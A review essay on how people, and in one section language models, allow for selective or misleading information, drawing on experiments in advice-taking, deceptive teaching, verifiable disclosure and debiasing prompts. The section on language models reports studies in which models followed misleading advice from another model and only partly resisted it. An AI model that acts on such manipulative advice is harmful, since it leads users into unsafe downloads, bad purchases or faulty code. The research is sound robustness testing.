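*Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024) reports an experiment in which real players could gain by misleading each other. Two people answered the same questions online, one after the other. After a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or, by "spying", the first player's actual answer, and could then revise. The payment rewarded cooperation, competition or neither.

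Advice was least honest when the players were competing, and in that condition other people's information had the least influence overall. Players who could choose between getting advice and spying on the other player's answers preferred spying. This makes sense, because a rival may give bad advice but still wants to get their own answers right. By the same reasoning, competition is a reason to discount advice but not spied answers.

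The difference in influence between advice and spied answers was small and not entirely consistent. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which later adapted the task, reports that players moved on average 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers. When players could choose which kind to see, advice had more influence, perhaps because the players who asked for it trusted their partner. Vigilance may explain part of why people make too little use of what others know, but on average players also moved less than halfway towards spied answers, which they had little reason to distrust.

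### When the speaker's aim is unknown

Listeners often don't know what a speaker stands to gain or whom the speaker works for, so they have to infer both the speaker's aim and the truth from the same few statements.

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, simulated how listeners learn from speakers who may be trying to persuade them. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A credulous simulated listener assumed that speakers were trying to inform. It learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive ones easily misled it. A vigilant listener, which allowed for possible bias, needed more statements but came closer to the truth even when the speaker cared only about persuading. It did this by considering what else the speaker could have said.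 An investigator who wants the drug to look good would have said "most patients improved" if that had been true, so "some" suggests that it wasn't.

These results concern what an ideal reasoner could achieve. Real listeners may do worse, as the title of a 2026 follow-up by Fang, Hawkins and others suggests: *Selective truths: How speakers mislead and listeners miss it?*

*Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023) tested people with the rectangle game that Shafto and colleagues had used to study teaching. Its model extends the teaching formula by letting α, the teacher's helpfulness, be negative. Someone with a negative α favours examples that make the learner less likely to believe the truth, but still cannot lie.

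In the "fep" example, seeing one Dalmatian raised the probability that the word means "Dalmatian" from 50% to 75% when a helpful teacher chose it, and to 67% when it was picked at random. If the person choosing is trying to mislead you, with α = −1, the probability rises to only 60%, because someone who meant "dog" would show the Dalmatian two-thirds of the time to keep you uncertain. As α becomes more negative, the probability falls towards 50%, where the Dalmatian gives you no information. A learner who distrusts the person choosing the examples should therefore draw weaker conclusions from the same evidence.

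In the first experiment, 798 people tried to find eight rectangles on a 10-by-10 grid. For each rectangle they received four clues, which were points marked as inside or outside it. Some participants read that the clues came from Ellie. One group read that she was on their team and earned more if their guesses were close. Another read that she only labelled points that a computer had picked at random. Two more groups read that she was an opponent who earned more if their guesses were far off. Ellie knew that one of these groups was aware of her motive, and thought that the other was not. The remaining participants saw the same kinds of clues but learned nothing about who had chosen them. Everybody saw identical clues for two of the eight rectangles, so any difference between the groups' guesses on those two had to come from what they believed about the source.

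The differences were small. People with a helpful Ellie drew slightly tighter rectangles around the points, but people who knew she was working against them also drew fairly tight ones, as if they were still learning from a teacher. They had understood the story, since more than 80% of them correctly said at the end that she had been unhelpful.

In the second experiment, 804 people played the same game, but saw the true rectangle after every other round. Participants whose clues did not come from a helpful provider now drew wider rectangles. But those with an opponent answered as if the clues were random, which is not how one should answer an opponent according to the model. Many of them wrote that they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

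At the end, people identified their provider as helpful, random, misleading or uninformative, and the table gives the percentage who were correct. For both kinds of opponent, the researchers counted either "misleading" or "uninformative" as correct.

| Provider | Told her aim | Not told | Told, and saw some true rectangles | Not told, but saw some true rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 82% | 46% | 94% | 76% |
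| Random | 64% | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| Opponent who thinks she has your trust | 83% | 5% | 81% | 3% |
| Opponent who knows you suspect her | 89% | 47% | 82% | 47% |

Someone guessing blindly would have been right half the time, because two of the four answers counted as correct for an opponent. The 47% in the bottom row is therefore no sign that people recognized her as an opponent. The 5% and 3% in the row above are far worse than guessing, so this opponent's clues must have looked trustworthy, as she intended when she chose clues that resembled a helpful teacher's. It is more surprising that people still did not recognize her as an opponent after seeing the true rectangle four times.

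The full study, *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), concludes that people assume a provider is helpful unless feedback shows otherwise, and adjust too little even then. In a third experiment, people also struggled to stop treating random clues as helpful, especially if they had previously chosen clues for someone else. Playing the speaker first may have made participants in the Stick Contest think harder about why someone had chosen a stick, but here it seems to have made people see a purpose where there was none.

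People coped better with a biased contestant than with Ellie because the contestant's motive in the Stick Contest points to an obvious rule, which is to show the longest stick. Someone who wants you to guess the wrong rectangle can choose clues in many ways, and the best way depends on how much they think you trust them. Participants knew that Ellie was an opponent but not which clues she would choose, so they could not work out what her clues meant. Most participants could recognise a motive, but they lacked the separate skill of correcting for it.

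### What speakers do when they expect suspicion

Ransom and colleagues studied the same problem from the speaker's side. They gave 96 students in Leuven seven awkward situations and asked what they would say. In one, a man who has had gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas, where he won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 on other games. His wife asks whether he gambled. The students told the whole truth 37% of the time and lied outright 10% of the time. They chose an evasive remark, such as "there were a lot of people gambling", 15% of the time, and a true but misleading one, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", 37% of the time.

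A speaker who misleads with a true statement risks helping a careful listener work out the rest of the truth. An evasive answer reveals nothing, but it can make the listener suspicious. The better choice for the speaker should therefore depend on how suspicious the listener already is.

To test this, the researchers had people play a pirate who knows which of four treasure maps is genuine and must give an explorer a hint without lying. A misleading hint resembled one of the false maps, although some misleading hints also ruled out one or two maps. An uninformative hint fitted all four maps, and a helpful hint fitted only the genuine one. In a first experiment with 120 students, fewer people chose the misleading hint when it ruled out more maps. The number of deceivers among the six sailors who might have sent the hint made no difference, even though the explorer supposedly knew that number.

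A second experiment made the explorer's suspicion plainer. Its 76 participants read that the explorer thought the hint came from either a teammate or an opponent. This time, participants chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer trusted them, and gave uninformative hints when the explorer expected a trick. Uninformative hints were the most popular choice overall, unlike in the gambling story, possibly because the explorer could not press for a better answer as the wife could.

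A listener known to be vigilant may therefore hear fewer misleading truths but also learn less, because speakers who would have tried to mislead a trusting listener say something uninformative instead. It also matters whether the speaker can tell how suspicious the listener is. The null result in the first experiment suggests that people do not track this closely unless told explicitly.

### Language models in the same tests

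Wu and colleagues gave several of these tests to large language models, which people increasingly use to read advertisements and reviews for them. In the circle-counting game they adapted from Watson and Morgan, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their answers more towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people do. In the stories about credit cards, houses and medicines, the judgements of four leading models of the time correlated with human ones at 0.92 to 0.94. Three models built to reason at length before answering did worse, at 0.64 to 0.86. The researchers then gave three models 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and asked them to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel benefited from the deal. The product ratings correlated only weakly, below 0.2, with the Bayesian prediction from the other two ratings. Adding a sentence that told the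 models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the best correlation to 0.31. The weak correlations do not necessarily mean the models were wrong, because an advertisement also describes the product, and nobody knew how good the products were.

Newer models have a similar gap between judging advice and acting on it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models choose safe downloads, online bargains and code changes, with or without advice from another model. The models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with advice meant to mislead. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave an average of −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice. A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the 40 points lost to bad advice. A program that evaluated the advice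 separately recovered 36, but it lowered success with good advice by 17 points. By these figures the models scored about 67% with bad advice and 74% with good advice, both close to the 71% they scored without advice, so the program did little more than make them ignore the adviser. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) proposes a test that would expose this by pressing a model to change both right and wrong answers, since a vigilant model should change only the wrong ones and a stubborn model would change neither.

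## Do people see through selective disclosure when money is at stake?

Economists who study persuasion have mostly focused on verifiable disclosure, in which a sender has evidence that a receiver can check, and may hide it but cannot forge it. A restaurant, for example, can leave its hygiene grade out of the window but cannot put up a better one. In laboratory versions, senders earn more when receivers form a high opinion of what is on offer, and receivers earn more when their opinion is accurate.

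### Why hiding bad news should not work

In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed, in separate papers, that a sender should gain nothing by hiding bad evidence. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If products are rated from 1 to 5 and buyers assume that one without proof of its rating is average, it sells for 3. Sellers of products rated 4 or 5 can get more by proving their rating. Once they do, only products rated 1 to 3 are sold without proof, so buyers will pay only 2 for them, and the seller of a 3 now has a reason to prove its rating too.

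| Qualities whose sellers stay silent | What silence is worth | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | Sellers of 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Seller of 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Seller of 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. Once it is complete, buyers can infer quality from a seller's silence as surely as from proof, just as a blue ball from the person with the bag, who preferred red, could only mean that there was no red one.

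The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the evidence, because otherwise silence could have an innocent explanation. Buyers must also assume the worst about everything the seller leaves out, as Montero and Sheth (2019) point out in *Naivety about hidden information*.

Suppose instead that 60% of buyers always take silence to mean 3, while the other 40% reason correctly, and sellers can't tell them apart. If only the seller of a 1 stayed silent, the average buyer would pay 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.2, for a product without proof. The seller of a 2 would rather get 2.2 than 2, so they stay silent too. Products without proof are then worth 1.5 on average and sell for an average of 2.4. The seller of a 3 still does better by disclosing, so the unravelling stops there. The naive buyers pay 3 for products worth 1.5 on average, and the seller of a 1 gains the most from them.

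### How receivers read silence

In laboratory experiments, receivers are usually not sceptical enough about information that senders withhold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game and asked them what they expected of each other. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was, at least without repeated feedback.

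Receivers' choices followed from their stated beliefs, so their mistake was in how they interpreted silence, not in how they acted on that interpretation. Senders who hid bad news were responding sensibly to the receivers they faced. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, describe the same pattern as the usual result when a product has only one feature that matters.

A 2000 study by the economist Alan Mathios examined salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Makers of low-fat dressings had already labelled them voluntarily, but most fattier dressings had no label. Unravelling had therefore begun with the best products and then stopped. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Shoppers who had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles would have had no reason to switch when the labels appeared, although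 the labels may also have made some shoppers think about fat for the first time.

### When there is more evidence than room

A seller with a single fact can only reveal it or hide it, but a journalist or defence lawyer usually has far more evidence than there is room for, and can mislead even while using all the space available. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared concealment with selective disclosure in one experiment. Concealment means showing less than one could, and selective disclosure means filling the available space with the most favourable items from a larger pool.

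The players were 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked with letters, in different proportions.

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of those balls. The receiver then said how likely the urn was to be red, on a scale from 0 to 100. Senders earned more the higher this guess was, whatever the true colour. Receivers had the best chance of winning a prize if they reported their honest belief.

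K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50, giving six versions of the game. Each student played only one version and knew both numbers. Senders and receivers kept their roles for 30 rounds but changed partners every round. After each round they saw the colour of the urn and all the balls the sender could have shown. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, when players had had time to learn.

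When N equals K, a sender can conceal balls but has no larger pool to select from. In the solution that Farina and colleagues tested, the sender always shows the K best balls, and the receiver assumes that any hidden ball is no better than the worst one shown. The game has other solutions, including one in which nobody shows anything because receivers would treat showing a ball as a bad sign. The tested solution is the only one in which better evidence always leads to a higher guess.

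The table works out what a receiver should believe when K is 1 and senders always show their best ball.

| Balls the sender draws | Chance of having an A to show, red urn | Chance of having an A to show, yellow urn | Correct belief in red after an A | Correct belief in red after a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% | 0.8% |
| 50 | practically 100% | 99.5% | 50% | practically nil |

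As with the bag of red and blue balls, a larger pool makes an A weaker evidence and a B stronger evidence. A B from a sender with one ball is mild evidence that the urn is red, but a B from a sender with ten balls is almost proof that it is yellow.

These two effects oppose each other, so a larger pool can either help or harm the receiver. Farina and colleagues used the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess to measure how much receivers could learn. It is 1 if the guess always reveals the colour and 0 if it reveals nothing. When senders can show three balls, the theory predicts that this correlation rises from 0.69 with three draws to 0.84 with ten, then falls to 0.22 with fifty. It approaches zero as the number of draws grows, because almost every sender will have three As to show.

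### Senders who would not mislead

Most senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The table's fourth column shows what a perfect reasoner could have learned from the senders' actual messages.

| Balls drawn, and how many the sender may show | Share of the permitted number that senders showed | Predicted correlation | Correlation for a perfect reasoner facing real senders |
|---|---|---|---|
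| 1, may show 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10, may show 1 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 50, may show 1 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 3, may show 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 10, may show 3 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 50, may show 3 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Senders who could have shown every ball they drew hid more than a third of them. The theory allows senders to hide Ds, because a receiver who assumes the worst treats a missing ball as a D, so a sender loses nothing by hiding one. But hiding only Ds would have meant hiding at most 22% of the balls when K was 1 and 27% when it was 3. Senders with larger pools almost never left space empty, and they showed much better letters. Of all senders, 56% chose the best available balls in at least four-fifths of their rounds.

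The most surprising result is that senders with 50 balls revealed so much about the urn. When they could show one ball, a perfect reasoner could have achieved a correlation of 0.38, compared with a prediction of almost zero. Farina and colleagues traced this to a minority of senders whom they call deception averse. When the urn was red, these senders showed their best balls like everyone else, but when it was yellow, they held back their good balls and often showed their worst, so an A from them reliably indicated a red urn.

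This honesty cost them money. Among senders who could show three of ten balls, the deception-averse group earned an average of 32 points a round, against 60 for those who followed the theory. A hundred points were worth $1.20, so the difference was about 34 cents a round. With 50 balls, the averages were 51 and 65. These averages are rough, because the deception-averse group included only about three of 33 senders with ten balls and about six of 35 with 50. A sender's earnings also depended on which urn the computer picked.

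Farina and colleagues relate this behaviour to the reluctance to lie that economists have found in other experiments. Nobody could lie in their game, but a real A could still lead a receiver to choose the wrong urn. These senders may also simply have wanted the receiver to win the prize, which would have led to the same choices.

Either motive would help explain a puzzle in earlier research. Senders in experiments usually reveal more than theory predicts when they can say anything, and less when their disclosures are verifiable. The theory of verifiable disclosure normally predicts that senders will reveal everything, so they can depart from it only by revealing less. In Farina and colleagues' game, senders could err in either direction, and both errors occurred. Some senders hid bad balls, while others refused to exploit good ones.

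### How far receivers allowed for selection

Receivers understood that a larger pool made the evidence weaker, but they did not adjust enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had drawn one ball, which is the correct answer, and at 64% when the sender had drawn 50. With 50 balls, the correct answer would have been 50% if all senders had shown their best ball. Some did not, so an A was slightly stronger evidence than that, but guesses were still about 10 points too high on average.

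To compare all six versions, Farina and colleagues gave each message a grade-point average, with an A worth 4, a D worth 1, and a missing ball counted as a D. They then compared messages with the same average. When senders could show one ball, receivers guessed 17 points lower if the pool contained 50 balls instead of one, but they should have guessed 26 points lower. When senders could show three, receivers guessed 28 points lower if the pool contained 50 balls instead of three, but they should have guessed 43 points lower. In both cases they made about two-thirds of the right correction. That is somewhat better than Enke's participants did on average, but Farina's receivers had 15 rounds of practice first and knew that the sender wanted to influence them.

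The next table shows how far guesses exceeded the best guess, in points out of 100. The best guess depends on what senders actually did, so it accounts for the deception-averse minority.

| Balls drawn, and how many the sender may show | Overestimate, all messages | After a full set of balls | After silence | Correlation between guess and urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, may show 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.31 |
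| 3, may show 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 | 0.59 |
| 10, may show 1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | – | 0.26 |
| 50, may show 1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | – | 0.23 |
| 10, may show 3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | – | 0.62 |
| 50, may show 3 | 12.1 | 11.3 | – | 0.15 |

In the first two rows, a full set contains everything the sender had, and receivers judged it fairly well. They were much too optimistic about senders who showed nothing. This error was about the same size as the error after a full set from a larger pool, except that receivers did reliably better when senders could show three of ten balls. The comparison involving three balls is not very precise, because only 39 messages in that version were empty.

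Selection nevertheless did more harm overall, because it affected almost every message from a sender with a larger pool. Where senders could only conceal, about a third of single-ball messages were empty, and receivers handled the rest fairly well. The harm from selection was clearest in the last version, where a perfect reasoner could have reached a correlation of 0.39 but receivers reached only 0.15. They missed much of the information that the deception-averse senders had given up money to provide.

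However, with three balls to show, raising the number of draws from three to ten left the average overestimate unchanged, at about 5 points. Farina and colleagues report an increase of 6 points, but it appears only after they adjust for the letters shown, because receivers made different errors with good and bad messages.

### A mixture of naive and careful receivers

Farina and colleagues explain the errors by adding naive receivers to the theory. These receivers, a fixed share of the total, treat an A as a ball drawn at random and learn nothing from silence. The others reason perfectly and know how senders behave.

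Suppose a third of receivers are naive, senders may show one ball, and senders always show anything better than a D.

| What the receiver sees | Careful receiver's belief in red | Naive receiver's belief | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An A from a sender with one ball | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Nothing from a sender with one ball | 18% | 50% | 29% |
| An A from a sender with 50 balls | 50% | 82% | 61% |

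A naive receiver's estimate is 32 points too high both after silence and after the selected A, so one kind of naivety can produce similar errors in response to concealed and selected evidence. If a third of receivers are naive, the average error is about 11 points in both cases, close to the 9.9 and 10.1 that Farina and colleagues found. The match is only approximate because real senders did not always follow the theory.

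The model is appealing because one assumption accounts for two mistakes that economists had mostly studied separately. But it does not explain why receivers' estimates were also about 5 points too high after they saw the only ball a sender had, when taking it at face value would have been right. The averages are consistent with either a third of receivers being naive or everyone correcting two-thirds of the way. In Enke's experiments, few people consistently corrected partway, which makes the first possibility more plausible, but the task was different.

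The size of the stakes may matter too. Receivers' prizes were worth 90 cents, and under the scoring rule small errors barely reduced the chance of winning. A guess 10 points too high lowered that chance by about one percentage point, which cost the receiver less than a cent on average and earned the sender 12 cents. Even the naive receiver's error of 32 points cost only about 9 cents a round. Senders therefore had a much stronger incentive to exploit naivety than receivers had to overcome it. Outside the laboratory, a misled buyer may lose a lot more and might think harder.

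Governments usually respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory. When senders had larger pools, requiring them to show K balls would have changed little, because they already did. For the version with a single ball, Farina and colleagues used players' actual behaviour to simulate such a rule. The correlation between guess and urn stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and rose to 0.34 if they read the compulsory evidence correctly on average. The gain was small partly because the rule would also force deception-averse senders to reveal good balls from a yellow urn.

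Requiring senders to show more of a larger pool looks more promising. When senders had ten balls, receivers did far better if the sender could show three instead of one, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.26. With 50 balls, the correlation was 0.15 when senders could show three and 0.23 when they could show one. That difference was not statistically reliable, but the theory predicts that letting senders show more balls always helps receivers.

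### Chosen evidence and random evidence

Farina's senders always chose what to show. Another way to test receivers is to let chance select the evidence in some rounds and a persuader select it in others. Alexander Brown and Daniel Fragiadakis compared the two in a 2019 working paper, *Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction*. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, used a game based on a theory of how researchers choose where to run trials. This choice can make real trials misleading. In a 2015 study of Opower, an American programme to reduce household energy use, Hunt Allcott found that trials at the first ten sites, which the sponsoring company had chosen, greatly overstated the average effect at the next 101.

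In the game, a project consists of two bins, each equally likely to hold 50 red balls or 50 blue ones. Every red ball is worth one point, so the project is worth 0, 50 or 100. A persuader picks one bin, and both players see its colour. The decider, who does not learn which bin it was, either accepts the project or keeps 10, 40 or 70 points. The persuader earns money only if the decider accepts.

In the first 30 rounds, the persuader knew nothing about either bin, so the choice of which one to show was effectively random. The other bin was still equally likely to be red or blue, so the project was worth 75 points on average if the bin shown was red and 25 if the bin shown was blue.

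In the next 30 rounds, the persuader saw the colour of one bin before choosing which to show. The best strategy is to show that bin if it is red and the other one otherwise, so the decider sees red unless both bins are blue. When the decider sees red, the bins are equally likely to be red–red, red–blue or blue–red, and the project is worth (100 + 50 + 50) / 3, or about 67 points, on average. When the decider sees blue, it is worth nothing. A decider who could keep 70 points should therefore accept the project after seeing a red bin chosen at random, but reject it if an informed persuader chose the bin. A decider who could keep only 10 points should accept after seeing a blue bin chosen at random, but reject if an informed persuader chose it.

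Persuaders followed the best strategy 84% of the time. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2019), the earlier version of the article, reports how the deciders responded. Eighteen of them faced a human persuader, and eighteen others faced a computer that always used the best strategy.

| What the decider saw and could keep instead | Persuader | Accepted when the bin was random | Accepted when the persuader had inside information |
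|---|---|---|---|
| A red bin, 70 points | Computer | 65% | 46% |
| A red bin, 70 points | Human | 51% | 46% |
| A blue bin, 10 points | Computer | 88% | 37% |
| A blue bin, 10 points | Human | 60% | 43% |

A perfect reasoner who expected the persuader to use the best strategy would go from 100% to 0% in every row. The deciders moved in the right direction but much too little, and they reacted more strongly to a chosen blue bin than to a chosen red one. They seem to have found it easier to see that bad evidence from a persuader is damning than that good evidence from one is weak.

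The results with human persuaders overstate deciders' mistakes. If persuaders depart from the best strategy 16% of the time, a blue bin is sometimes their mistake, and the project behind it is worth about 12 points on average, so accepting it instead of keeping 10 is correct. The project behind a red bin is worth just under 69, so a decider who accepts it instead of keeping 70 loses only about one point. The rows for the computer are the better test because it never made mistakes. In those rows, deciders who saw a blue bin accepted a project that was certainly worthless 37% of the time.

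All participants played the random rounds first, so they may have carried habits over from them. The samples were also small. Still, the use of a computer makes it less likely that participants accepted bad projects out of kindness.

Inside information did not always harm the deciders. A decider who can keep 40 points instead of accepting the project wants to accept whenever at least one bin is red. If shown a random bin, this decider may see blue while the other bin is red, and wrongly turn the project down. An informed persuader shows blue only if both bins are blue, so the decider avoids that mistake. But when deciders could keep 70 points, the persuader's choice hid the difference between one red bin and two. In theory, rational deciders would then stop accepting anything, and persuaders would be worse off for having inside information. In the experiment, the deciders kept accepting,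 and the persuaders profited.

### Competing sellers

In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) ran an experiment in which sellers could report information selectively and buyers bid for their products. Competition led sellers to disclose more, but it also made buyers more naive, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra disclosure.

Penczynski and colleagues found that simply describing a market as competitive rather than a monopoly made buyers less sceptical. The researchers compare this to the Peltzman effect, the idea that people take more risks when they feel safer, as when drivers with seat belts drive faster. Buyers seem to have treated competition as protection. A firm could exploit this by drawing attention to its rivals.

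More senders can leave receivers worse off even if everybody reasons perfectly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people have different prior beliefs, each expects better information to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. A sender who disagrees with the receiver therefore expects a second sender's evidence to move the receiver partway toward the first sender's view. If disclosing evidence costs money, the first sender then has less reason to disclose, and the receiver may end up with less information than one sender would have provided. If hiding evidence costs money instead, the second sender's evidence makes hiding less worthwhile, and the receiver ends up with more information.

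### Tests that nobody else knows about

Farina's receivers knew that the sender had drawn ten or 50 balls, but patients and doctors seldom know how many trials a drug company has run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses senders who run one test in public and may then run more in private, revealing only the results that help their case. The paper is motivated by the trials that companies run after a drug has been approved. It cites DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who found that only 41% of 4,209 trials whose results were legally due had reported them within a year.

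If the receiver knows how many private tests the sender can run, the secrecy does no harm. The sender can run exactly that many worthless tests and publish every result, which proves that nothing is hidden. Secrecy becomes a problem when the receiver does not know the number, because the sender cannot prove that the list is complete.

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a receiver who chooses an action worth 0, 2 or 3 to the sender. The receiver picks 0 if the chance that the product is good is below one third, 3 if it is above two thirds, and 2 in between. Suppose the public test leaves that chance at one half, so the receiver would choose 2. A sender with a private test that reveals the truth can publish a good result, which raises the action to 3, and withhold a bad one.

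When the sender shows no further result, a careful receiver has to consider that the sender may be hiding a bad one. If the sender has a private test with probability q, a sender with a good product stays silent with probability 1 − q and one with a bad product always does. Given silence, the chance that the product is good is then (1 − q) / (2 − q), which is one third at q = 1/2. If the receiver thinks q is higher than 1/2, they respond to silence with action 0, which hurts senders who never had a private test as well as those who hid a bad result.

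Dai and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings where the sender always wants the receiver to choose a higher action. If the best public test sometimes leaves the receiver with a belief that the sender could improve by revealing the truth, some kinds of uncertainty about the number of private tests make the sender worse off than if private tests were impossible. If the best public test never leaves the receiver with such a belief, the sender can rely on that test alone. The result assumes that receivers reason correctly about silence. Naive receivers would keep choosing 2, so senders would profit from private tests and have little reason to give them up.

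## What helps people allow for evidence they were not shown?

Most of the remedies researchers have tested prompt people to think about missing evidence, as Enke's one-line reminder did. His participants could work out roughly what each missing number was, but someone reading an advertisement or listening to a doctor usually can't infer what they haven't been told.

### Listing what you don't know

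An older remedy for overconfidence, "consider the alternative", is to write down reasons why an answer you rejected might be right. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) compared it with "consider the unknowns", which is to write down facts you lack that would help you answer. If the question is which of four cars has the largest engine, you might write that you don't know whether one of them is an SUV.

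In their first comparison, 254 people in Los Angeles answered eight general knowledge questions with four options each and said how confident they were in each answer. Overconfidence is the gap between average confidence and the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Reasons for an alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
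| Missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |

People who listed missing facts became less confident. Those who considered an alternative stayed just as confident but got more answers right, presumably because some saw that another option was better and switched.

In the second comparison, 250 people answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one. Listing unknowns lowered overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, and considering the alternative lowered it from 4.5 to 3.4, but the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. Listing unknowns helped most on topics where people had been too confident, such as calories and atomic weights. Overconfidence on those topics fell from 15.3 points to 6.8, while confidence on other topics hardly changed. A good remedy should work this way, but the difference in effect between topics fell just short of statistical significance.

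Nobody had chosen which facts these people would lack, so the missing facts could have pointed either way, and becoming less sure was the right response. When a source has filtered the evidence, people should adjust their estimate as well as become less sure. If you see four high numbers and know that the source hid the low ones, for example, you should lower your estimate. Brenner and colleagues' question about the other side's arguments at least made students think about evidence that pointed the other way.

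Walters and colleagues also point out that a prompt can only bring out gaps that people can recognise. For example, an intelligence analyst who doesn't know that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium won't notice that she has no information about a country's uranium, however hard she tries to list unknowns.

### Pointing out what an advertisement omits

Consumer researchers get around this problem by naming the missing features. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022) showed 132 students an advertisement for a holiday in Cancun that mentioned five features, including an ocean view and a 24-hour gym. Some students rated these features and four unmentioned ones before saying how likely they were to choose the holiday, on a scale from 1 to 7. They averaged 4.7, compared with 5.9 for the other students. They also wanted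 more information, with an average rating of 5.9 against 4.5.

These figures are for students in a neutral mood, with about 33 in each group. The researchers used a word-association task to put other students in a good mood, and those students were less keen on the holiday even without the cue, at 5.0. Mantel and colleagues think that a good mood helps people notice omissions for themselves. In another experiment, on pens and calculators, the researchers swapped the mentioned and unmentioned features for some students. The cue still lowered interest, so the students were not just reacting to a less attractive set of features.

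The cue clearly made people think about what was missing. It is harder to tell whether it improved their judgement, because the holiday was invented and its unmentioned features had no true values. An interest rating of 4.7 is more cautious than 5.9 but not necessarily more accurate.

Shoppers could also learn in advance which features matter. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues, 2023), students read a guide to eight important features of air conditioners. They then chose between two brands described only by four other features, or put off the choice to find out more. A control group did not see the guide.

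| When students chose | Weight given to unmentioned features | Confidence, out of 9 | Put off the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading the guide | 20% | 5.2 | 49% |
| A week after reading it | 14% | 6.9 | 30% |
| Without reading it | 15% | 5.8 | 46% |

Students who had just read the guide gave more weight to what the descriptions left out. Students tested a week after reading it no longer had that advantage, yet they were more confident than those who had never read it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that they had forgotten the details but still felt well informed. However, about half of the delayed group did not come back for the second part. Those who did were similar in age and other demographics to those who didn't, but they may have been more decisive.

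### Saying that someone withheld it

People can also get a cue that the omission was deliberate. Sah and Read (2020), in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, asked 493 people online to imagine looking for a doctor. They saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings and estimated the fifth. The city's doctors averaged between 78 and 85 out of 100 on each rating.

The average estimate was 77 when the researchers said they had removed the fifth rating at random, and 76 when they said the doctor "did not provide" it, so people treated the doctor's decision much like random removal. The estimate fell to 70 only when the researchers said the doctor "refused to provide" the rating.

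In a second experiment, with 1,104 people, the missing rating was for trustworthiness and could be anything from 51 to 99. Sah and Read asked how likely people were to choose the doctor with and without the rating, then calculated the break-even rating, below which a doctor would do better to hide their rating.

| What the profile showed in place of the rating | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 87 |
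| A labelled box, left blank | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

If people assumed the worst, as the theory of unravelling requires, the break-even rating would be 51. The blunt wording closed more than half the gap between 87 and 51. Asking people to estimate the missing rating before they considered choosing the doctor had no reliable effect on their choice.

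In a third experiment, 709 people saw a profile without the doctor's star rating. Half had to explain why it was missing and consider the lowest rating the doctor would have shown before saying how likely they were to choose the doctor. This lowered the average likelihood from 42 to 36 out of 100 when the profile said the doctor "did not provide" the rating, but made no reliable difference when it said the doctor "declined" to provide it. Across all the groups, 86% of people gave an explanation in which the doctor had left the rating out on purpose. Only one person concluded that the rating was probably the lowest possible. Most people therefore understood that the omission was deliberate but drew only a mild conclusion from it.

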